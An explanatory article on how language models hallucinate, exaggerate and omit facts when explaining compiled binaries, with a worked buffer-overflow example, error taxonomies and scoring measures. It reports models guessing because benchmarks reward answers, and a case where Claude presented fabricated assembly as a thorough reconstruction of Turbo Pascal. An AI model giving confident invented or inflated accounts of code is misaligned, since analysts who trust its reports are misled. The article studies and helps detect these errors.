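# Hallucinations, exaggerations and omissions when language models explain binary code, and how analysts detect them

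## How a compiled program becomes an AI explanation

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. The analyst has only the binary, the compiled program stored as machine instructions, and uses tools to turn those instructions into text a person can read. Malware usually comes as a binary, as do most commercial programs and the firmware in routers and cameras. Analysts now also ask large language models what this code does. The answer may contain invented facts, overstate what the code shows or omit something the analyst needed. Some of these problems start before the model is used, because the text it is given is already a reconstruction.

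### One program in four forms

*Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2022), an early test of the idea, shows a small C program at most stages of this process, along with a model's answers about it. The program opens a network socket and waits for messages. A message that starts with q makes it quit, and one that starts with d makes it delete every file in the folder whose path follows the d. The function that handles this, `do_run`, is about a dozen lines long. It sets aside a 1,024-byte buffer, receives a message into it, looks at the first byte and passes the rest to a second function, `del_in_dir`.

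Compilation turns source code into machine instructions and drops information the processor doesn't need. Comments and local variable names disappear, so a variable called `buffer` becomes a position in memory. Types, such as the difference between a number and the address of some text, survive only as the sizes and positions of memory accesses. An optimising compiler may also rearrange loops or copy one function into the body of another. Function names can survive in a symbol table, but the developer can delete that table too, which produces a stripped binary.

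A disassembler writes the machine instructions out as readable assembly language, nearly one to one. It has little to infer, although in a stripped binary even finding where each function begins is a research problem of its own. A decompiler goes further. Tools such as Ghidra and IDA Pro's Hex-Rays infer variables, types, loops and conditions from the instructions and print a C-like text, often called pseudo-C. They can't do this with certainty, since many different source programs compile to the same executable. The line that handles the delete command looks roughly like this along the way:

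| Form | The delete command |
|---|---|
| Source code | `if (buffer[0] == 'd') del_in_dir(&buffer[1]);` |
| Disassembly | Compare one byte with 0x64, the code for the letter d; jump ahead if they differ; load an address; call a function |
| Decompiled, function names kept | `if (local_418 == 'd') del_in_dir(auStack1047);` |
| Decompiled, stripped | `if (local_418 == 'd') FUN_001012c9(auStack1047);` |

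The source has one buffer, which Ghidra shows as two variables: the single character `local_418` and the array `auStack1047`, which begins one byte later in memory. (You can tell from the names, since hexadecimal 418 is 1048.) The decompiled function receives the network message at the address of `local_418`, then passes `auStack1047` to the function that deletes the folder. A reader who doesn't notice that the variables are adjacent will think nothing fills the array, and miss that the sender of the message chooses the folder.

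Pearce and colleagues questioned code-davinci-001, a version of OpenAI's Codex, about each version of the program. Given the source, the model correctly described a server that can delete files in a directory and a message format consisting of a d and a path. Given Ghidra's output, it answered that the program's purpose was to create a backdoor, and it described the message only as a string of length 0x400. The split buffer may explain why it missed the message format, but the experiment changed too many things at once to tell. On the stripped version, the model still identified the function that deletes files, but it gave the port as 54321, a number that appears nowhere in the code, even though the real constant was still there.

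Decompilation is not the only cause of errors. When given the original source code of a second program, an industrial controller, the same model's explanation included a safety limit of 1.0 on the accumulated error, which the code does not have. Pearce and colleagues then expanded the test to 136,260 questions, and the model answered 72,754 correctly, about 53 percent. On the true/false questions about their security and control programs it scored 49.7 percent, no better than random guessing. Codex is long out of date and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but compiled code still goes through the same stages before it reaches a model.

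### What decompilers get wrong

In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) compared decompiled functions from four decompilers with their source, line by line. They sorted the differences into 15 top-level categories, with 52 labels in all, and distinguished differences that only make the code harder to read from those that change its meaning.

One of their examples is a short function that fills in the fields of a record. Hex-Rays decompiles the source line `encoder->end = buffer + size` as `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2`. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader learns only that a sum is stored eight bytes past some address. The source function returns nothing, but the decompiled version returns its first argument, probably because that value happened to be in the register used for return values. A model that outputs "the function returns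 a pointer to the encoder" therefore describes the decompiled code accurately but is wrong about the source.

Text can also turn into numbers. In another of their examples, assembled from patterns in their sample, a closing brace followed by a line break appears as the integer 2685. The two characters have the codes 125 and 10, and a processor that reads both bytes as one number gets 10 × 256 + 125. An analyst who suspects this can quickly convert the number back to text. A model may do so too, or it may explain 2685 as a size, an error code or a magic number.

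Dramko and colleagues had the source to compare against, which a working analyst does not. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FidelityGPT*, therefore cut the taxonomy down to six distortions that show in the decompiled text itself:

- record and array accesses written as pointer arithmetic
- text shown as numbers or as references to other places in the binary
- loops and conditions in an unnatural shape
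- redundant variables and assignments
- unexpected return values
- macros and symbols that don't fit the code around them

They excluded missing variables and code because even an expert often can't tell that anything is missing without the source. This is the worst case for an explanation, because even the most careful reading of the decompiled text can't recover a statement that isn't in it.

FidelityGPT, also a repair tool, uses GPT-4o to label distorted lines and then rewrite them. In a test on 620 functions, its labels had 83 percent precision, meaning that about one in six labelled lines had nothing wrong with them. Zhou and colleagues manually counted 94 percent of the lines it marked as fixed as real improvements, but only 64 percent as corrections when they excluded changes that just made the code easier to read, such as better names.

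The number of errors found in decompilers depends on how thoroughly they are tested. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for testing decompilers automatically. According to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), that work found that Ghidra incorrectly decompiled 4,515 of roughly 93,000 functions, a little under 5 percent. *Bin2Wrong* (2025) generated unusual binaries to provoke errors in seven free and commercial decompilers and found 48 new bugs, 30 of them confirmed. Most functions therefore come out with their logic intact, but the analyst doesn't know which ones.

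Decompiled code that a model has cleaned up can compile and still be wrong. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) found that the best pairing of decompiler and model produced code that compiled again for 73.8 percent of the binaries. Of those, 22.3 percent reproduced any of the original program's behaviour, and 1.2 percent matched its printed output exactly. Recompiling code is a harsher test than reading it, since one wrong type can crash a program whose logic an analyst would still follow. The choice of decompiler mattered far more than the choice of model. The share that reproduced any behaviour ranged from 1.1 to 22.3 percent when only the decompiler changed, and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent when only the model changed.

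*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering whether these distortions harm a model's understanding. The researchers had nine models analyse two small programs and scored each write-up on seven points of understanding. When they secretly replaced the decompiled code with the original source, the average score rose by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. They found no significant change for the leading commercial models as a group (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The strongest models of 2026 therefore seem to cope with ordinary distortions, at least in small programs. But the source of both programs had been public, so the researchers could not rule out that some models had seen it in training.

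### What the analyst wants to know

The same summary of a program can be useful to one reader and inadequate for another, because they need different information. A malware analyst wants to know what an infected machine will do, and which traits of the code can identify it elsewhere. A vulnerability researcher is looking for a flaw that an attacker could use. Others need to check whether a vendor's patch is in the shipped program, or to recover the equations in an old industrial controller whose documentation is missing.

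The best description of how reverse engineers work predates language models. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to reopen a recent job and demonstrate how they had done it. Malware analysts and vulnerability researchers worked in much the same way, although malware analysts paid more attention to network calls and vulnerability researchers to memory management.

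Analysts begin with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 participants listed the program's text strings and the system functions it calls, to find the parts worth examining. Next, analysts scan those parts, mostly without reading line by line, for signs such as a known constant, a familiar sequence of calls or a loop of a certain shape. They form hypotheses from these signs and test them with focused experiments. One participant thought he recognised the encryption algorithm Blowfish in a piece of malware. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's code, ran both on a file of zeros and checked whether the results matched. Analysts use the results of their experiments to refine their questions, then return to scanning.

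The first two phases rely mainly on static analysis, which means studying the program without running it. Static analysis can cover every path through the code, including paths that no test would take, but it has to approximate what the program would do. Most of the experiments use dynamic analysis, in which the analyst runs the program, often in a debugger, and watches the values in memory. This gives a definite answer, but only for that run. Thirteen participants checked hypotheses this way. Nine fell back on reading carefully line by line when the code was simple or hard to run, and Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

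The study's sixteen participants are too few to show how common any of these habits is, but one of them made a remark that bears directly on models. He worked mostly in decompiled code and knew that his colleagues disapproved, because disassembly is safer. His answer was that "Hex-Rays is only wrong in specific ways". When he saw an infinite loop that made no sense, he knew to suspect the decompiler, but someone who reads only a model's summary of that function never sees the loop.

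### How analysts use models

In the simplest arrangement, the analyst copies a function into a general-purpose chat model and asks about it. The model receives only that function and whatever the analyst adds, without the functions that call it. A plugin inside the decompiler makes copying unnecessary. The analyst selects a function and asks for a summary or better names, and the answer appears beside the code. Basque and colleagues gave analysts this type of assistant in a large controlled experiment.

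In the newest approach, the model acts as an agent and operates the tools itself. Doria and colleagues let each of nine models call 61 IDA Pro functions for decompiling, following references and inspecting data, but the models could not run the program. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored within one point of the ten best human analysts on both programs. These models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 47 to 75 minutes for the humans.

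The agents worked differently from the analysts Votipka and colleagues describe. On one program, about 86 percent of the human analysts' function views were returns to a function they had already seen, compared with 8 percent of the agents'. Human analysts also write down what they learn. Of the 16 in Votipka's study, 14 renamed variables as they worked and 14 took notes. The best-performing agents never used their renaming and commenting tools, and presumably relied on the conversation to keep track of what they had found. That works as long as the program fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In a sample of 4,000 real binaries, the complete decompiled code exceeded even a million-token window for 1.9 percent of Linux system files and 39.1 percent of Windows applications. Disassembly takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code.

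Analysts commonly ask a model for four things: a summary of a function, the name of the algorithm it implements, meaningful names to replace `FUN_001012c9` and `param_1`, and a search for vulnerabilities. A name is also a very short explanation, and once it is in the analyst's database, it affects how they read every function that uses it. Judging whether code is vulnerable usually requires looking at more than one function, because an otherwise dangerous copy is harmless if the caller has already checked the length.

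Research in this area has grown quickly since the 2022 quiz. In *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace its growth from Pearce and colleagues to 48 peer-reviewed studies by July 2026. They compare their survey with seven others from 2025 and 2026, most of which cover wider security topics or narrower ones such as malware. *SoK* (2026), a review that also covers older machine-learning methods, counts 246 papers since 2015. Of these, 78 are mainly about detecting malware or assigning it to families, 15 about recovering the names of functions and variables, and six about summarising code in words.

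## The three kinds of error and how to tell them apart

A model's explanation of a function usually mixes right and wrong claims, so it helps to judge each one separately. A claim is the smallest statement that an analyst can check separately against the program. "It decrypts the message and sends it to a server" contains two claims, because a program could do one without the other.

A hallucination is a claim about something the program does not contain or do, such as the port number 54321 that Codex gave in the 2022 quiz. An exaggeration describes something real in the code but claims more than the code supports. If a function opens a network connection and a model calls it a backdoor, the connection is real, but programs open connections for many other reasons. An omission is a fact about the code that the reader needs for their task but the explanation leaves out.

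Analysts can find hallucinations and exaggerations by checking what the model wrote. To find omissions, they have to start with the code, or with a list of what they need to know, because there is no sentence to check.

### Checking a claim

The questions work best in this order:

1. Does the thing the claim describes exist in the program? If it doesn't, the claim is a hallucination.
2. If it exists, does the code support the claim at its full strength? If so, the claim is supported. If not, it is an exaggeration.
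3. Once every claim has a verdict, what does the task need that no claim mentions? Each such fact is an omission.

The check for existence comes first because there is no point asking how strongly the code supports a claim about something that isn't there. The strength of a claim often depends on a single word, such as "always", "only", "secure" or "impossible", that covers more cases than the analyst is likely to have looked at. The check for omissions comes last because a detail missing from one sentence may appear in another.

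"The program" here means the machine instructions, not the decompiled text. A claim that repeats a decompiler's mistake, such as the split buffer in the 2022 quiz, therefore fails the test. A better model might make the same mistake, and the analyst has to check the disassembly to catch it.

Sometimes the right verdict is "undecided". Suppose a model sees only one function and writes that its input comes from the network. The function itself may not show whether this is true, but the functions that call it will. Until someone checks them, the claim is unverified, not false. The code may never settle some other claims, such as which group wrote a piece of malware.

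### A worked example

The function below is an invented example. It takes the address of some data and the data's length, and it contains a flaw.

```
        push   rbx
        sub    rsp, 0x40          ; make room for 64 bytes
        cmp    esi, 0x40          ; compare the length with 64
        jg     reject             ; signed "greater than"
        movsxd rdx, esi           ; length for memcpy, as 64 bits
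        mov    ebx, esi           ; keep the length for later
        mov    rsi, rdi           ; copy from the input
        mov    rdi, rsp           ; to the stack buffer
        call   memcpy
        xor    eax, eax           ; start at byte 0
next:   cmp    eax, ebx
        jge    done
        xor    byte ptr [rsp+rax], 0x5A
        inc    eax
        jmp    next
done:   mov    rdi, rsp
        mov    esi, ebx
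        call   checker
        jmp    exit
reject: mov    eax, -1
exit:   add    rsp, 0x40
        pop    rbx
        ret
```

A decompiler would turn this into something like the following:

```c
int FUN_00101189(void *param_1, int param_2)
{
  byte local_48[64];
  int i;

  if (param_2 > 64)
    return -1;
  memcpy(local_48, param_1, (long)param_2);
  for (i = 0; i < param_2; i++)
    local_48[i] = local_48[i] ^ 0x5A;
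  return checker(local_48, param_2);
}
```

The function returns -1 if the length is above 64. Otherwise it copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer on the stack and XORs each byte with the constant 0x5A, which flips selected bits. Then it passes the buffer to `checker` and returns its result.

The flaw is in the instruction `jg`, which treats the length as a signed number, one that can be negative. The 32 bits FFFFFFFF stand for -1 when signed and for 4,294,967,295 when unsigned. Since -1 is not greater than 64, a length of -1 passes the check. The copying function `memcpy` takes its length as an unsigned 64-bit number, so -1 becomes 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The copy runs off the end of the buffer and will usually crash the program. If the compiler had used `ja`, the unsigned version of the same jump, the function would have rejected this length. The decompiled code shows the difference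 only in the type of `param_2`, which is `int` instead of `uint`.

Now suppose a model explains the function like this (the explanation is also illustrative):

> The function rejects lengths above 64. It copies the input to the stack and decrypts it with RC4. The length check makes a buffer overflow impossible. The function then returns the checker's result.

The explanation contains five claims:

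| Claim | What the code does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The function rejects lengths above 64 | Compares the length with 64 and jumps to the rejection if it is greater | Supported |
| It copies the input to the stack | Calls `memcpy` with a stack buffer as the destination | Supported |
| It decrypts the input with RC4 | XORs every byte with the same constant | Hallucination |
| The length check makes an overflow impossible | Stops lengths above 64 but lets negative ones through | Exaggeration |
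| It returns the checker's answer | Leaves the result of `checker` as its own return value | Supported |

RC4 is a cipher that builds a 256-byte table from a key, keeps shuffling the table and XORs each byte of data with a value taken from it. The example function has the XOR but no table or key, so there is no RC4 in the program. The length check does exist and prevents some overflows, but it is wrong to call overflows "impossible".

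The explanation also omits that the comparison is signed, which makes the claim about overflows look sound. The buffer holds 64 bytes and the function rejects any length above 64, so nothing too long could reach the buffer if lengths were never negative. A reader who knew that the comparison was signed would have a reason to consider negative lengths.

Even if the overstated sentence were deleted, most readers would still conclude from the true claims about the limit and the copy that the function is safe. An explanation can therefore mislead readers even when every sentence in it is correct, if it omits the one fact that would have prevented the mistake.

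### Support rate and coverage

The support rate is the share of an explanation's claims that the program bears out. In the example it is 3/5, or 60 percent. Coverage is the share of the facts needed for the task that the explanation conveys. Suppose the analyst wants a general understanding of the function and needs six facts:

- the limit of 64: conveyed
- the copy to the stack: conveyed
- the XOR with 0x5A: missing
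- the signed comparison: missing
- the call to the checker: conveyed
- the return value of -1 on rejection: missing

Coverage is 3/6, or 50 percent. The RC4 claim lowers both measures because it is false and replaces the sentence about XOR that the reader needed.

An explanation can also score perfectly on one measure but not on the other. One that consists only of "the function copies its input to the stack" has a support rate of 100 percent but coverage of 1/6. One that includes all six facts plus the claim that an overflow is impossible has complete coverage, but only six of its seven claims are supported.

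Calculating a support rate requires only the explanation and the program. Calculating coverage also requires a reference list, which someone who understands the program must write before reading the explanation. What belongs on the list depends on the task. Listing every fact about even this short function, such as which register holds the length during the loop, would amount to repeating the disassembly, and a summary should leave most of that detail out.

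In some fields, every missing detail is an error. *Mitigating hallucinations and omissions in LLMs for invertible problems* (2025) describes a method in which a model translates tables of logic conditions into hardware code and back, and the resulting table is compared with the original. The translation must preserve every detail, so the original table serves as the reference list. The method can still miss a mistake in one direction if a mistake in the other direction cancels it out. A four-sentence summary of a function isn't meant to contain enough detail to rebuild it, so a summary needs a different standard.

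The same explanation gets a different score when the task changes. A malware analyst who only wants to decode captured messages needs the XOR and its constant, so the explanation scores 0/1. A vulnerability researcher needs the limit, the copy and the signed comparison, so it scores 2/3, even though the missing fact is the vulnerability.

Basque, Doria and colleagues built a reference list of this kind for the experiment with 48 analysts in *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026). The analysts had to explain in writing how to obtain a protected piece of text, called the flag, from each of two small programs. The researchers gave one point for each of seven checkpoints and an eighth for a fully correct solution. In the program called RPC, the checkpoints included the number of the operation that reads the flag, the use of the time to seed the random numbers, and the names of three known algorithms.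 The other program, Secrets, contains the sorting algorithm Quicksort, but identifying it earned no point because the function that uses it is not involved in getting the flag.

Two researchers scored the 96 write-ups separately and agreed on 753 of 768 points, so people can score coverage consistently once the list and the task are fixed. Doria and colleagues later turned each program's seven checkpoints into yes-or-no questions and used GPT-5.1 to grade their AI agents' 630 write-ups, which meant checking 4,410 answers. They tested GPT-5.1 on write-ups that experts had already scored, and its high-confidence judgements reached about 96 percent precision.

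A checkpoint score doesn't replace the support rate, because a write-up earns points for what it mentions and loses none for false statements. One point in RPC required only a mention that the data were "encrypted" or "hashed". A write-up could earn that point and then describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

Neither measure reflects how serious an error is. In the example, the RC4 claim and the overflow claim each lower the support rate by 20 percentage points. An analyst who believes the RC4 claim will look for a key, fail to find one and probably return to the code, but one who believes the overflow claim will move on to another function and have no reason to come back. Trivial claims can also inflate the support rate. Five more true claims, such as "the function takes two parameters", would raise it from 60 to 80 percent without correcting the dangerous overflow claim. One remedy is to mark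 the facts on the reference list that could change the analyst's decision, and report separately whether the explanation conveys them.

The support rate also depends on how finely researchers split an explanation into claims. "Decrypts the input with RC4 and a 16-byte key" could count as one false claim or two. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the researchers split explanations in a similar way.

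### Borderline cases

*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) describes a system that detects malware by matching a program's functions with known malicious ones, and then has a language model explain the match. When Karbab checked some of these explanations against source code, the invented references were mostly algorithm names that were too specific. For example, the model labelled a custom rolling hash as CRC-32, a standard checksum used in ZIP files and elsewhere.

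Karbab counts this as a fabrication, but it could also be called an exaggeration, since the function does compute a hash. Splitting the statement into two claims resolves the disagreement. The claim that the function computes a hash is supported, but the claim that the hash is CRC-32 is a hallucination, because the program doesn't contain that algorithm. An analyst who trusts the label will compute standard CRC-32 values and find that none of them match. The RC4 claim in the worked example splits in the same way.

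A harder case is a function that follows a known algorithm with one constant changed. If a function based on CRC-32 produces different output from a standard implementation, the accurate description is "a variant of CRC-32" rather than "CRC-32". An analyst can check by running both on the same input, as the participant in Votipka's study did with Blowfish.

An explanation can name the right algorithm and still exaggerate. The Secrets program encrypts its files with AES, a respected standard, but its key depends on only two bytes. There are therefore at most 65,536 possible keys, and a computer can try them all very quickly. A model that wrote "the program protects its files with strong AES encryption" would be wrong to call the encryption strong.

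A description can be complete without naming the algorithm. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring AI agents on reverse-engineering puzzles, gives separate credit for recognising a transformation and for naming it. An agent that notices a loop XORing data with a constant gets credit for understanding it even if it never gives the textbook name. For a similar reason, Basque and colleagues' eighth point makes up for some missing details when a participant has clearly understood the whole. In the worked example, "XORs each byte with 0x5A" tells the reader everything needed to decode the data without an algorithm name.

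*Reveree* also has a separate stage for stating the concrete conditions a valid input must meet. The signed comparison in the example would belong there because it determines which lengths the function accepts. An agent could recognise every algorithm in a program and still fail at this stage.

A vague claim can pass the test and still explain very little. "The function validates and processes its input" is true of the example and of a great many other functions, but it conveys none of the six facts, so only checking coverage shows how little it explains. If a model hedges, writing that the loop "may be RC4", the analyst should ask whether the code leaves this possibility open. The example code rules out RC4 because it has no table and no key.

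The code doesn't fully support even the word "decrypts". XOR with a constant can both hide data and recover it, so the instruction alone doesn't show which is happening. The function transforms the data just before checking it, which makes decoding more likely, but a careful explanation would present this as an inference.

### Other ways to divide the errors

Researchers have no standard way to classify these errors. Hu and colleagues sort the studies in their survey by features such as aim, method and evaluation, but not by the type of error models make. Researchers who have studied errors use different categories depending on their research questions.

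Basque and colleagues classified mistakes in the analysts' own write-ups, not in the model's output. They used "fabrication" for descriptions of something nonexistent, such as a buffer overflow that RPC doesn't have, and "misclassification" for incorrect descriptions. An overstated claim would be a misclassification. Calling the XOR loop RC4 could count as either, because the loop exists but the description of it is wrong. They had no category for omissions, which show up as missing checkpoints.

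Karbab sorts claims into supported, partially supported and unsupported. "Partially supported" has a narrower meaning than "exaggerated" because of how AsmRAG works. The system gives its model the function under analysis and a similar one from known malware. A claim is partially supported if it holds for the known function but is hard to recover from the function under analysis, for instance because of obfuscation. The claim that an overflow is impossible would count as unsupported, as would the RC4 claim. The boundaries of this middle category are also hard to judge. When a human expert re-labelled 200 claims that Claude Opus 4.5 had judged, 16 of the 19 disagreements involved that category.

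Karbab's definition of "supported" also has a gap, because it requires a claim to hold for both functions. A statement that is true of the function under analysis but not of the known malware fits none of the three definitions. This matters little for a system built to explain why two functions resemble each other, but it makes the scheme awkward for judging ordinary summaries.

Research on text summarisation has an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a study of errors in code written by models, defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source text and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source can't verify. Both false claims in the worked example are intrinsic, since the code contradicts them. A claim that the input comes from the network would be extrinsic if the model had seen only this function,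 but reading the callers could show that the claim is supported or intrinsic. For binaries, the category therefore depends on how much of the program counts as the source. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses the two terms in much the same way, but *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, calls self-contradictory or nonsensical output intrinsic and output that contradicts outside facts extrinsic. Anyone comparing studies has to check which meaning each one uses.

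*Beyond Functional Correctness* also describes a later division between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's request or contradict another part of the answer. Factuality matters when an explanation mentions library functions. If a model wrote that `memcpy` returns the number of bytes copied, an analyst could not find the mistake by reading the example function. The analyst would need to check the C library's documentation to learn that `memcpy` returns the destination address.

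Two schemes from neighbouring fields do include missing information. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested whether models could work out hidden systems from their inputs and outputs alone. Two experts reviewed 20 failed attempts for each type of system and found two common patterns, overcomplicating programs and overlooking parts of mathematical equations. Overlooking is similar to omission, but it means the model failed to work something out, whereas a model explaining a binary may have noticed a detail and not mentioned it.

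The closest match comes from Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*. They had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 bug reports, and three of the researchers labelled the results as supported, incomplete or fabricated. Applied to the worked example, the main schemes would give these labels:

| Scheme | "Decrypts it with RC4" | "Overflow impossible" | No mention of the signed comparison |
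|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, exaggeration, omission | Hallucination | Exaggeration | Omission |
| Basque and colleagues | Fabrication or misclassification | Misclassification | No label |
| Karbab | Unsupported | Unsupported | No label |
| Intrinsic and extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | No label |
| Nirujan and colleagues | Fabricated | Probably fabricated | Incomplete |

How a study classifies errors can considerably change the hallucination rate it reports. In the bug-report study, 12.3 percent of the material was fabricated and 47.9 percent was incomplete. Nirujan and colleagues count both as hallucinations, which gives a rate of about 60 percent. Counting only invented content would have given about 12 percent. They also capped the summaries at 180 or 90 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the model had to leave out some details.

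## Invented facts

A decompiler prints placeholders for information it can't recover. It prints `FUN_001012c9` for a function whose name is gone and `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type, so an analyst can see that something is missing. A language model explaining the same code usually replaces these placeholders with something specific. The replacement is often right or close enough, but when it's wrong, the reader gets an invented fact worded as confidently as the rest of the explanation.

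### How gaps turn into claims

Suppose the decompiled code contains `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means four bytes stored 40 bytes past some address. A model explaining the code has to call those bytes something. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) point out in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* that turning such an expression into ordinary C forces a model to supply a field, type or function name that the binary doesn't contain. The model picks one that fits the pattern of similar code, and `timeout` would be reasonable in a function that handles a network connection. The label alone may do little harm, but if the explanation adds that the connection closes when the timeout expires, it describes behaviour that may not exist.

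Arithmetic can go wrong in the same way. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) includes a function that fills an array with numbers that start at the input size and go up by two. A model's first reconstruction was readable and compiled, but it calculated elements as `(i + 1) * 2 + size`, which gives wrong values. A summary based on that version would repeat the mistake. *SoK* describes a tension between making output readable and making it behave like the original.

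A familiar constant, string or loop shape can also lead a model to name an algorithm that the code doesn't contain. The constant 0x9E3779B9 is well known from the small cipher TEA, but it also appears in the ciphers RC5 and RC6 and in ordinary hash table code. Human analysts use the same signs to form hypotheses, which they then test, but a model may present its first association as a finding.

Names guessed in earlier steps can also cause errors. Suppose a plugin has given the name `rc4_decrypt` to the function in the worked example. When the model later explains a caller that contains `rc4_decrypt(msg, len)`, it may report that the program receives RC4-encrypted messages. Nothing in the text distinguishes a guessed name from one the developer wrote. Language model researchers call this build-up of errors snowballing. It plausibly happens with binaries too, but the size of the effect is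 unknown.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation of why a model doesn't write "unknown", with one part for each stage of training.

During pretraining, a model learns to produce text like the text in its training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They use the model's own probabilities to classify each statement, and prove that a model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

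error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the training data. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but δ would then be large, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

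The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A stripped function's original name is similar, because a model has no rule for working out whether the developer called it `del_in_dir` or `wipe_folder`.

The port number that Codex invented in the 2022 quiz is a different case, because the real constant was in the code it received. Kalai and colleagues report a similar error by DeepSeek-V3, which answered in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the word has one. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models should therefore misread fewer constants, but they still can't recover a name that the developer deleted.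 They also can't be expected to decrypt a string when the key isn't in the file, so "I don't know" is the correct answer there.

The second part of the explanation is that, after pretraining, developers tune models to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 percent sure can expect 0.3 points from answering and none from abstaining, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The checkpoint scores that Basque and colleagues used for reverse engineering have a similar weakness, because they don't deduct points for false statements.

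Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points. Suppose a model has 60 percent confidence that a function computes CRC-32. Under ordinary grading, its expected score for giving that answer is 0.6 points. With the penalty, the expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so answering "I don't know", which scores zero, is better.

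Kalai and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) dispute the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* and attribute hallucinations to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They argue that a transformer must always produce another token and has no internal record of what information it has learned, so it continues the pattern where its training data is thin. In their view, even "I don't know" is another learned pattern, so better scoring would change how often hallucinations appear without removing the cause.

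Their evidence comes from an external checker that compares a model's answers with a structured body of facts and blocks any it can't validate. They report that it prevented all false answers. This shows that outside checks can work, but it doesn't rule out training as a way to reduce guessing. Evidence also suggests that models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models were reasonably good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions were correct.

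*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but do not separate the two experimentally. It is therefore hard to say which one led a model to invent a particular port number. An analyst can still check many claims about the code against the binary itself without settling this question.

### Invented instructions in Turbo Pascal

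Invented instructions are the easiest invented facts to disprove, because real instructions leave specific bytes in the file. They can still get past a careful user. *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed* (March 2026), by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, analyzes a 1980s program that fits a text editor and a Pascal compiler into 39,731 bytes. Willison wondered whether Anthropic's Claude could interpret the executable.

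Willison used the ordinary Claude chat website. He asked Claude to read the article, find a copy of the program and explore the zip file he attached. Then he asked for an interactive page containing the whole binary, divided into labelled segments, with assembly code and a readable, heavily annotated reconstruction. The result looked thorough. It had hex dumps, annotated disassembly and a colour-coded map of 17 segments, including a floating-point engine, a parser and an x86 code generator.

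Willison had GPT-5.4, set to "xhigh" reasoning, check Claude's intermediate files for obvious hallucinations, and it found none. Because the stakes were low, this gave him enough confidence to publish the page on 20 March.

A Hacker News reader called rep_lodsb, who knew assembly language, then examined the code generator, the part of the compiler that writes machine instructions. Claude's version had a routine named `EmitByte`, which writes one byte of output, and another named `EmitCall`, which writes a call instruction. The reader thought this was far too little for even a simple code generator, and found more specific problems:

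- `EmitByte` saved the register AX and restored it afterwards, although nothing in between changed it.
- The addresses left three bytes for an instruction that needs four.
- `EmitCall` began with `mov al, 0xe8`, which the processor stores as the bytes B0 E8. A search for those bytes showed that the snippet wasn't anywhere in the file.
- The routine for system calls ended with `ret 1`. This removes an extra byte from a stack that works in two-byte units and leaves it misaligned.

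The unnecessary save and restore could have been poor programming, and the address could have been a labelling mistake. The missing bytes leave no such explanation. (Finding B0 E8 would have proved much less, since the same two bytes could occur in data or inside other instructions.)

Willison added the criticism to his post on 24 March under a heading that called the work "hallucinated slop". He also gave it to Claude and asked for another review of the code. The new review agreed with the criticism and described Claude's work as a mixture of genuine analysis and fabricated assembly, with the fabrication covering "roughly half the binary". This is the only estimate of the total, and it is weak because it came from the model that had made the mistakes, after Willison had shown it the criticism.

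The cause isn't certain either, because the shared conversation doesn't show the code that Claude ran. The reader suspected a disassembler that works straight through a file without separating code from data. Almost any sequence of bytes forms valid x86 instructions, and another commenter found the menu text "Write block to file" disassembled as if it were code. If so, Claude would have had a listing full of nonsense and a request for a complete, readable reconstruction, and filling the gaps with typical compiler code would be a natural failure.

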